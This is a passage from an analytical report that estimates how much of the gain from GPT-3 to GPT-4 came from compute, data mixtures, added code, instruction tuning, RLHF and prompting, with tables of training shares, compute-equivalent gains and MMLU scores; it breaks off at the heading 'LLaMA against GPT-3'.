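A data mixture is the set of sources a model learns from and the share of training each one gets. Developers filter it by discarding pages that look like poor text, using either simple rules or a small classifier trained to recognise good examples. They deduplicate it to avoid training on copies of the same page. They weight the sources, giving some a larger share of training than their size would suggest. They can also add a kind of text that was scarce before, and between 2020 and 2023 the most important addition was program code.

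OpenAI filtered, deduplicated and weighted GPT-3's training text. Brown and colleagues report each source's share of the resulting mix, and the third column below adds the share it would have had if OpenAI had sampled sources in proportion to their size.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share by size | Share of training | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
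| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

In GPT-3's training data, WebText2, an expanded version of the web collection used to train GPT-2, got almost six times the weight its size would have given it. OpenAI set the weights by its own judgment of each collection's quality, which left room for later teams to choose them by experiment. None of the five sources was a collection of program code, so any code GPT-3 learned from just happened to appear in the other text.

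### A clue to GPT-4's mixture

OpenAI has not disclosed which sources it used for GPT-4's training data, or how it weighted or filtered them. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, provides an indirect clue. Developers usually build one by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, so the order of the merges depends on what was in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses that order to estimate that code made up 0.7% of the sample for GPT-2's tokenizer, which GPT-3 also used, and 62.6% of the sample for GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, according to the newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

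The text used to train a tokenizer need not resemble the text used to pretrain the model. The same method estimates that code made up 19.2% of the training text for the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models, but *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 4.5% of Llama 2's pretraining mixture was code. OpenAI very probably trained GPT-4 on far more code than it used for GPT-3, but the 62.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

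### Crossing old and new data with old and new designs

The most direct comparison of data with design is an experiment published in September 2026. Two researchers chose one public model recipe (a design with its training settings) and one public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, which has about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more heavily filtered. The researchers trained combinations of recipe and corpus from scratch with budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

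The two researchers used the same tokenizer throughout and looked for the best balance of model size and data for every combination and budget. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because comparing losses on one fixed text would have favored a corpus that resembled it. To get a compute-equivalent gain, they took the score of the old combination at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the new one reached it.

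| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over the whole period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

The joint figure of 15 comes from compounding 1.57 over six years. The researchers attribute 3.24 times as much of the gain to data as to the recipe (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 66% of the gain and the recipe for 34%.

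The two separate gains multiply to 44, three times the joint gain. This is odd because the researchers also report that data and recipe hardly interact. In a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, adding a fixed number of points for each corpus and each recipe explains 88% of the variation in scores. If scores rose by a constant amount with every doubling of compute, such additive effects would imply a joint gain near 44. Either scores don't rise that steadily, or the two kinds of improvement overlap more than the grid suggests. The grid is also noisy, with only one run for each combination. The joint rate is safer to use because it doesn't depend on an assumption about how the parts combine.

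If methods improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, they would have improved by a factor of about 3.5 over the 2.8 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Compute grew by a factor of 65, so it would account for 77% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The figure of 3.5 covers data and design but excludes the Chinchilla allocation, because the experiments gave even the oldest combination of data and design its own best balance of model size and amount of data. If OpenAI did correct that balance for GPT-4, the 3.5 would be multiplied by a further 1.6 to 4, based on the corrected Chinchilla constants. Methods would then account for a total factor of 6 to 14, and compute for 61 to 71% of the gain.

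### Why the rate may not hold for GPT-4

The rate of 1.57 is an average over six years, and progress may have been slower between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The factor of 12 is measured from the public data of 2019, but OpenAI was already filtering Common Crawl and favouring its better sources for GPT-3 in 2020, so it had made part of that gain before the period began. The measurement ends with UltraFineWeb, which appeared two years after GPT-4.

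The difference in scale is a bigger problem. The largest training run in the experiment used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute and a two-millionth of GPT-4's. The two researchers expect data quality to matter less in large models. A small model wastes much of its limited capacity on bad text, while a large one can take in mediocre pages and still learn from the good ones. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large compute budget has to repeat the same pages many times, which works less well than using a bigger collection of lower average quality.

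But the gain from newer data may also grow with scale, because larger training runs need more text than the old corpus contains. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. Training on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did, would have required 33 passes through OpenWebText, and the corpus's small size, which did no harm in the experiment, would have become a serious handicap. It's hard to say which effect is larger at GPT-4's scale.

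The figure for recipes also excludes the engineering that keeps long runs on thousands of chips stable and fast, because a run as small as 10¹⁹ FLOP hardly needs it.

### The choice of test

In the grid experiment, models trained on the Pile, a public corpus from 2020 that many developers used, did much worse on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, parliamentary debates and program code from GitHub. Most of these sources probably help little with OLMES, which consists mostly of questions in ordinary English prose. On a coding test, the Pile would very likely have done better than OpenWebText, because OpenWebText contains so little code.

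The ranking of recipes also depends on the test. GPT-NeoX, an intermediate recipe, did worse than GPT-2 on OLMES at 10¹⁹ FLOP but better by loss on another educational web corpus. The researchers suspect that noise in OLMES explains the discrepancy.

OpenAI's preferred measure has a different bias. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed text that it keeps out of training. The loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the text comes from OpenAI's codebase, so adding code to the training mixture should lower this loss even if the model gets no better at history or law. Compute-equivalent gains depend on the test even more for changes in data than for changes in design, because developers can choose data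 to suit a test.

### Better filters at larger scale

In 2024 a large group of university and company researchers opened a public testbed for such comparisons. It provides 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed training recipes and 53 tests, so that participants compete only by choosing and cleaning the text. The organisers relied on a classifier to pick out good pages for their best corpus. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens from this corpus, and it did about as well across the tests as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had taken 6.6 times as much compute.

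Better data explains only part of the 6.6-fold difference in compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, to get a small model that is cheap to run, and extra compute late in such a run improves the model little. The corrected Chinchilla formula allows a rough adjustment. If both developers had chosen model size and data quantity to minimize training compute, reaching Llama's loss would have taken about 2.5 times as much compute as reaching the other model's loss. This suggests that better filtering cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.5, although the estimate applies the formula well beyond the training runs it was fitted to.

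In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl cites reported gains of 6 to 9 times from data work, including filtering, curation and the use of text generated by other models.

Results from small data experiments carry over to larger models to some extent. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 corpora and models with up to a billion parameters, with three runs for each setting. In about 80% of comparisons, the corpus that was better for a model of 150 million parameters was also better at a billion. That helps a developer choose a corpus, but about one choice in five was still wrong after model size grew less than sevenfold. GPT-3 is 175 times larger than the largest of these models. Even when the ranking holds, the size of the advantage may change.

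### Adding program code

Yao Fu and Tushar Khot suggested in 2022 that pretraining on code was partly responsible for the better reasoning of OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 models, according to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024). The idea is plausible because programs are full of long chains of steps in which an early mistake spoils the result.

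An early test, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), seemed to confirm that code in the training data improves reasoning. A model with 2.6 billion parameters trained partly on code beat a similar model trained without code on most reasoning tasks. But the model with code was also trained on more text, about 42 billion tokens against 26.5 billion according to Petty and colleagues, so the comparison mixes the effect of code with that of more compute.

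Aryabumi and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, trained models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each and varied only the share of code. The model trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on reasoning tests in ordinary language than a model trained without code, and 3.4% lower on factual questions. With 75% code, reasoning scores were about the same as without code, but factual scores were 31% lower. A model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower on reasoning and 86% lower on factual questions.

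The order of training made a larger difference. A model trained first on code and then mostly on ordinary text, for a total of 400 billion tokens, scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone. The trends were similar for models with 2.8 billion parameters. The largest of these runs used about 2% of GPT-3's compute, which is far closer to GPT-3's scale than the grid experiment was.

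Petty and colleagues ran a second controlled experiment, with models of 374 million parameters and five runs for each mixture. In one series they replaced ordinary text with code, and in another they added code while keeping the amount of ordinary text the same. Code improved performance on arithmetic and on translating sentences into a formal notation. When code replaced text, the benefit for arithmetic peaked at 40 to 50% code. Code harmed performance on tasks about word structure, implied meaning and general knowledge, even when the amount of ordinary text stayed the same. Across the multiple-choice tasks in the first series, more code improved the best results and widened the spread between tasks, but the change in the average was not statistically significant.

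These effects are too small to explain much of the general improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. An 8.8% relative gain on GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9 would be about four points, out of a total rise of 42.5, and MMLU depends more on factual knowledge than Cohere's reasoning tests do. The benefit might be larger in bigger models, which can follow longer chains of reasoning, but no controlled experiment has shown this.

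In the Cohere experiment, models trained without code scored zero on HumanEval, which tests writing programs, and scores rose steadily with the share of code in the training text. GPT-3 also scored zero, while GPT-4 scored 67.0. Much of that rise must have depended on OpenAI adding code to the training text, however much the extra compute contributed.

### Whether "algorithmic progress" was mostly data

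According to Epoch AI, the researcher Beren Millidge makes the best argument that most so-called algorithmic progress is really better data. He notes that Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, with almost the same architecture, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to training text. Developers had moved from barely filtered web pages to text written or generated to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. He adds that the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each earn around a billion dollars a year, much of it, as far as he can tell, from large AI laboratories.

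Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed measurements. He proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute, and he expected the data to make more difference than the design. The grid experiment is close to that test, and data did make more difference, though only at very small scale.

Most of his evidence is from after GPT-4, when developers relied much more on synthetic data (text generated by a model) and distillation (training one model to imitate another). Epoch AI considers these two methods the strongest part of his case. It cites the early example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute. But distillation mainly helps a small model approach the performance of a larger one that already exists, and in 2022 OpenAI had no model better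 than GPT-4 to learn from. It could have used GPT-3.5 to generate exercises, especially in programming, where a computer can check the answers, but there is no public evidence of how much it did so.

An argument in *The sample efficiency black hole*, which also treats data as the main driver of progress, has the same problem. Open models now trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The essay says this is because anyone can train on a leading model's answers, while design tricks stay hidden. This may well explain how followers catch up, but it cannot explain how OpenAI got from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

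Even some of the recent progress in filtering depends on stronger models. The classifier used to filter the testbed's best corpus was trained partly on OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic questions and answers, as examples of good text. More generally, Epoch AI doubts that better data is enough to explain very fast progress, because some statistical studies still find it after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. The rival explanation is that the progress came from scale-dependent methods.

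The remaining data improvements between GPT-3 and GPT-4 were better filtering and weighting, added code, licensed text and a larger collection. At the grid experiment's yearly rate for data alone, the gain over 2.8 years would be a factor of about 3.2. The actual gain was probably smaller because GPT-3 had a head start and synthetic data played a small role. A factor of 2 to 3 on general tests seems a reasonable guess, with a much larger effect on coding. This estimate excludes human-written answers for tuning, which were added after pretraining.

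Millidge also believes that a model of GPT-4's size would have been much worse with GPT-3's data, even if OpenAI had found enough of it. GPT-3's five sources hold only 499 billion tokens, while GPT-4's estimated compute was enough to train on between 1.9 and 10 trillion. OpenAI would have had to train on the old collection between 4 and 20 times, so the new data helped partly by making the extra compute worth using.

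## Before-and-after tests of instruction tuning and RLHF

Testing a new design or dataset takes a separate training run for each version, so researchers usually use small models. Tuning is easier to test at full size, because a developer can measure a finished base model, tune it and measure it again. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the results seem to conflict. People greatly preferred the tuned GPT-3 to the original, but tuning hardly changed GPT-4's exam scores.

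### How OpenAI tuned GPT-3

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3's pretrained parameters, kept its design, and made versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, called demonstrations. Many of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote others themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts and their answers, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining.

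For the second step, the contractors ranked answers that the model had written. They saw between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting gave OpenAI many comparisons. It used them to train a reward model, a separate network with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

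P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers A, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model practised on about 31,000 prompts and wrote 256,000 answers. The reward model scored each one, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximised was

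r(x, y) − 0.02 × log( p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, p_new the probability that the model now gives to that answer, and p_old the probability it gave after the training on demonstrations. The second term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. Without it, the model can drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. In the final version, OpenAI also mixed in ordinary pretraining, with eight passages of GPT-3's original text for every practice answer.

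This training took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the training on demonstrations and 60 for the reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) The reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, five times the 0.31% that Davidson and colleagues estimated for the whole procedure. Their estimate leaves out the mixed-in pretraining text, which could add about 1.4% by itself if every passage filled GPT-3's 2,048-token window. Even the higher figure is tiny next to a 65-fold increase in compute, although it excludes the contractors' labour.

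### What the raters preferred

OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data it had not used for training. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompts began with a carefully chosen introduction meant to make it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, which had taken about 130 times as much compute to pretrain.

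Raters' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 held up in two checks. The test prompts came from people who were using InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little when they repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also had much the same preferences as the raters who had, which suggests that InstructGPT's advantage did not come mainly from learning those raters' personal tastes.

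In the experiment, tuning was worth more than a hundredfold increase in compute for following customers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that OpenAI would get more from tuning existing models than from training larger ones, at least for its customers' requests. But the preference result is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning, because about 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. GPT-3 often did badly on the open-ended prompts because it didn't attempt the task. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

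The same models compare very differently on standard tests. All the models in the table below saw solved examples before each question. The first three rows show percentages or similar scores out of 100, and the last shows BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
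| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

On these tests, the small InstructGPT scored within four points of the small GPT-3 and 11 to 23 points below the large one. Raters preferred its answers to the large GPT-3's because it followed their instructions, even though it was weaker on factual knowledge and reading comprehension.

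Tuning also lowered some benchmark scores. Without pretraining text mixed into the tuning, the large model's SQuADv2 score fell from 69.8 to 52.0 and its DROP score from 35.3 to 27.8. Adding that text recovered most of the loss when the prompt contained examples, but without examples the DROP score still fell from 27.5 to 15.2.

A small experiment in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) also separates the effect of size from that of tuning. The researchers gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT models a sentence with offensive words and feedback on how to remove them. At the smallest of four sizes, about 350 million parameters, GPT-3 got 1.0% right and InstructGPT 1.6%. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 got 38.5% and InstructGPT 35.6%. On this task, larger models did much better and tuning brought no clear benefit, although following feedback sounds like a skill that tuning should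 improve.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from a set of human exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams went up or down, but the changes nearly cancelled out. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining.

This is the most direct evidence on tuning for the period, because it involves GPT-4 itself. On multiple-choice exams, the compute-equivalent gain from RLHF was close to 1, meaning almost no improvement. The comparison doesn't cover essays, which are part of the bar exam, and OpenAI used only the tuned model for its top-10% bar exam result. A base model might have had the same legal knowledge and still lost marks because its answers drifted off the question.

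OpenAI also reports that tuning made GPT-4 more factual and better behaved. Its raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. The preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3, a model of the same size, was higher, at 85%. The prompts and raters differed, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable, but they fit the idea that preference depends more on whether a model has been trained to answer than on how much knowledge it contains.

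### Instruction tuning on many tasks

Google's researchers used public datasets for instruction tuning instead of customers' prompts. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, with ten wordings for each, and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them to produce FLAN. To find out whether the model could handle unfamiliar work, they sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task. Before testing FLAN on translation, for example, they tuned a copy of the original model on only the other groups.

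With no examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with examples. FLAN beat its own base model on most datasets too, which is a fairer comparison because FLAN and GPT-3 had different base models. Tuning used about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens), roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the pretraining collection.

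The benefit of instruction tuning depended on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning clearly improved the two largest on kinds of task left out of the tuning, but it made the three smaller ones worse, so a team that tried it only on small models would have rejected it. The researchers suggest that learning the tuning tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left over to learn to follow instructions in general.

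The gain from instruction tuning also depended on the task. FLAN did much better than its base model at answering questions and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. But it beat the base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, probably because most of these tests involve completing a text, which pretraining already teaches, so an instruction adds little.

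Google later applied the method on a larger scale to PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. According to *Large Language Models* (2024), the tuned version, Flan-PaLM, was tuned on 1,836 tasks and beat PaLM by 9.4% on average. *Transformer models* (2023) notes that Google also tuned PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters and included worked reasoning in the tuning data.

The average gain is larger than RLHF's effect on GPT-4's exam scores. This may be partly because Google chose training tasks that resemble academic tests, while OpenAI used RLHF to train for what users wanted. An experiment with InstructGPT supports this explanation. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data, and raters preferred InstructGPT to this model 78% of the time on customers' prompts. The FLAN-tuned model did about as well as an untuned GPT-3 with a good prompt.

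### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, needs no additional training. The user typically includes a few problems with worked reasoning, and the model then writes out its own steps. This helps with arithmetic and logic because each written step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the longer answers take up to ten times as much computation to generate.

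On two sets of school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM about as much as switching to the 540-billion-parameter version, which took nine times the training compute. But the PaLM models were trained on too little text for their size, so the larger one was a weak standard of comparison. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer family of models that probably had a better balance of size and training text. On seven of eight tests, chain-of-thought prompting improved results as much as multiplying training compute by 1.2 to 2. The figure for MMLU was 1.2.

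The calculation failed on the eighth test, a set of algebra questions. The prompting raised the accuracy of the newer family's 175-billion-parameter model by more than ten points, but the formula returned a gain of 0.05, which would mean that the prompting did as much harm as removing 95% of the training compute. This happened because the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the family's 52-billion-parameter model.

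Chain-of-thought prompting also affects one of the best-known comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI reports 57.1% for GPT-3.5 and 92.0% for GPT-4. But it lists chain-of-thought prompting only for GPT-4, and it included part of the GSM-8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. The 35-point rise therefore reflects a better prompt and practice on very similar problems, as well as any general improvement.

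### Converting the gains into compute

Davidson and colleagues used published results and ran no experiments of their own. Where the results allowed, they compared a small improved model directly with a larger plain one, as with Toolformer. Otherwise, they fitted a line to the plain models' scores against the logarithm of compute and used it to estimate how much compute a plain model would need to match the improved score.

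Their figures for four methods of the period vary enormously from test to test.

| Method | Highest gain reported | Gain on other tests | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt (2020) | over 26, on SuperGLUE (language understanding) | about 2 | none |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | over 67, on joining the last letters of words | 1.2 to 2 on most tests in the newer family | none |
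| Tuning PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific text (2022) | over 67, on hard mathematics | about 5 | about 10% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | over 3,900, on raters' preferences | none on many language tests | about 0.31% |

The first row isn't an improvement over GPT-3, since many of GPT-3's published results already used solved examples. The others came later.

The figure of 3,900 shows how the conversion can go wrong. It comes from multiplying two comparisons. Training on demonstrations raised raters' preference for a model's answers by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would, and reinforcement learning then raised it by more than a further 130-fold increase would. But Davidson and colleagues themselves doubt that gains from successive methods multiply in this way. They also call the preference measure "overly optimistic", because the reinforcement learning maximised those same preferences.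 Applied to GPT-3, a factor of 3,900 would make InstructGPT equal to an untuned model trained with about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 60 times the estimate for GPT-4. That may be true for following instructions, if an untuned model never becomes reliable at it at any size, but it is plainly false for passing exams.

A high compute-equivalent gain can mean either that a method helps a lot or that extra compute helps very little. InstructGPT has a reported gain of over 130 on three language tests, two of which test summarising. On the summarising tests, GPT-3's score for overlap with a reference summary was 0.182 at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.197 at 6 billion and 0.196 at 175 billion, so making the model larger barely improved the score. The small InstructGPT scored 0.214, and its advantage of 0.018 over the largest GPT-3 counts as a gain of over 130. The published scores for the two summarising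 tests are identical to the last digit for all twelve models, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

The third test is TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The small InstructGPT scored 28.5% to the large GPT-3's 25.1% with one prompt, and both scored 24.2% with another.

Fitting a line gives unstable results too. For PaLM tuned on scientific text, the direct comparison on hard mathematics problems gives a gain of more than 67, while the fitted line gives 1,700. When the model also answers each problem many times and submits its most common answer, the line gives 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these numbers implausibly high. They still stand by the broader finding that methods that take little compute often match the gains from ten or a hundred times the pretraining compute, at least in the areas those methods target.

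Figures this far apart lead to very different divisions between scale and method. With a factor of 65 for compute and 3,900 for tuning, scale accounts for 34% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, even before counting better data and design. If the tuning factor is 1, as on GPT-4's exams, tuning doesn't affect the division. Averaging the two tuning factors would have no clear meaning, because they describe different abilities.

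### Why GPT-3.5 is hard to attribute

Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a tuned version of which ran ChatGPT, does not isolate the effect of tuning, because compute and data changed too. OpenAI built the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 on a newer base model trained partly on program code. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3.5's training compute was around 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times GPT-3's, though they treat this as uncertain.

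GPT-3.5 scored 26 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU. Two relatives of PaLM in OpenAI's table of benchmark results give a rough idea of how much of this gain tuning could explain. Flan-PaLM, which had instruction tuning, scored 75.2%. U-PaLM, which had some extra pretraining of a different kind but no instruction tuning, scored 70.7%. The two differ in more than tuning, and the table lists GPT-3.5 without a version. Still, if tuning added around five points to GPT-3.5, most of the 26 came from the new base model. InstructGPT remains the better guide to the effect of tuning because it shares its base model with GPT-3.

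### Whether tuning adds ability

Many researchers think that a base model picks up the relevant knowledge and skills in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches it to apply them when asked. Others think tuning makes the model more capable, because a tuned model passes tests that a much larger base model fails.

The GPT-4 exam results favour the first view, and so do several details of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that over 96% of the tuning data was in English, yet the model became better at following instructions in French and at explaining code. It can hardly have learned French or programming from so few examples. In one test, they asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for. In the published example, it gave four multiple-choice options and no answer, but over repeated attempts it answered the question about half the time, which suggests that it already had the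 ability but did not use it reliably.

FLAN provides the best evidence for the second view. Wei and colleagues found that performance on unfamiliar kinds of task kept rising as they added more groups of practice tasks, with no sign of levelling off at seven groups. If tuning only taught the model to recognise an instruction, a few groups should have been enough. However, versions tuned on the same datasets without written instructions did much worse on new tasks. This supports the first view, since practice at the tasks themselves evidently wasn't the main benefit.

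Gains that remain when the prompt contains solved examples are better evidence of added ability, because the examples already show the model what to do. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, tuning raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 61.4% to 76.5% with such examples. This gain may overstate the added ability. The untuned 6-billion-parameter model scored 68.2%, so the large GPT-3 was probably performing below its real ability even with the examples. RTE also has only 277 questions, so scores vary by several points by chance.

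Another way to look for unused ability is to let a model make many attempts. In OpenAI's benchmark table, GPT-3.5 scores 48.1% on HumanEval by itself and 65.8% with CodeT, a method that generates many programs and uses tests to choose among them. The second score is close to GPT-4's 67.0%. GPT-3.5 could therefore write correct programs for many problems that it failed on the first attempt. Some of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may have been in reliability, which users value but which requires less new knowledge than the scores suggest.

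The disagreement is partly about what "tuning" covers. Tuning PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers took about 10% as much compute as pretraining, enough to teach it new mathematics. This was closer to further pretraining than to InstructGPT's tuning on 13,000 demonstrations. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers, which more plausibly adds ability in mathematics and programming. The evidence on the RLHF of 2022 and early 2023 fits the first view better.

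Tuning counts as method whether it adds new ability or mainly makes existing ability usable, but the difference matters for predicting future gains. In the second case, the base model's existing ability limits the benefit, and a second round of tuning will bring less than the first. A later developer would then need a better base model to repeat the improvement.

### Practice on test-like tasks

Tuning a model on tasks that resemble the test can also raise its score by more than its general ability, because the model learns the format and the typical kinds of question. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by excluding from training the whole group of tasks they were about to test. InstructGPT was tested on customers' prompts, and its training prompts came from the same kind of user. That was reasonable for a product meant for those users, but it gave InstructGPT an advantage over the FLAN-tuned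 GPT-3, which had been tuned on academic datasets.

The same thing can happen in pretraining, as with GPT-4 and GSM-8K, so testing a base model doesn't fully remove the effect. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's pretraining text, and left that benchmark out of its results. As developers added more questions and answers to pretraining text, the distinction between base and tuned models became less clear.

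Training on test-like tasks tends to favor newer models in comparisons, because their developers know the popular tests and have had more time to collect similar material. An older model with the same compute then looks less efficient than it is. The gain from this training still counts as an improvement in method, but it applies only to tests of that kind and is little guide to how the model will do on unfamiliar work. Researchers can correct for this by training both models on the same test-like tasks before comparing them, but only if the developers allow further training of their models.

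## Comparing released models with similar compute or similar scores

Experiments on design and data mostly use small models, and before-and-after tests of tuning cover only the last stage of training. But between 2020 and 2023, several laboratories trained base models on the scale of GPT-3 and published their compute and scores. A difference in score between two of these models comes from method if they used the same compute, and from scale if they share a recipe but used different amounts of compute.

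Real pairs never match this well. Two laboratories differ in data, design, tokenizer and skill at running large jobs, so comparing their models at equal compute measures the combined effect of all these. Laboratories also prompt their models differently on the same test. OpenAI's table of benchmark results lists Google's PaLM at 85.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with eight solved examples in the prompt. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports 53.0% for the same model on the same test without examples. Anyone who compared one model's score with examples to another's score without them would mistake this 32-point difference in prompting for progress.

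MMLU is the safest common test for comparing models because developers usually run it with the same five solved examples. All scores below are for base models given five examples. An asterisk marks an estimate.

| Model | Date | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 60.0 |
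| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 67.6 |
| PaLM-62B | April 2022 | 62 | 0.8* | 2.9 | 53.7 |
| PaLM-540B | April 2022 | 540 | 0.8* | 25 | 69.3 |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 | 0.3* | 3.2* | – |
| BLOOM | November 2022 | 176 | 0.4* | 4* | – |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 13 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 33 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 63.4 |
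| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 210* | 86.4 |

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the compute figures for PaLM, and the six-times rule then gives its number of tokens. OPT's number of tokens is the length of its planned learning-rate schedule. BLOOM took about a third more chip-hours than OPT on the same kind of chip, so its compute in the table is assumed to be a third higher.

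### LLaMA against GPT-3

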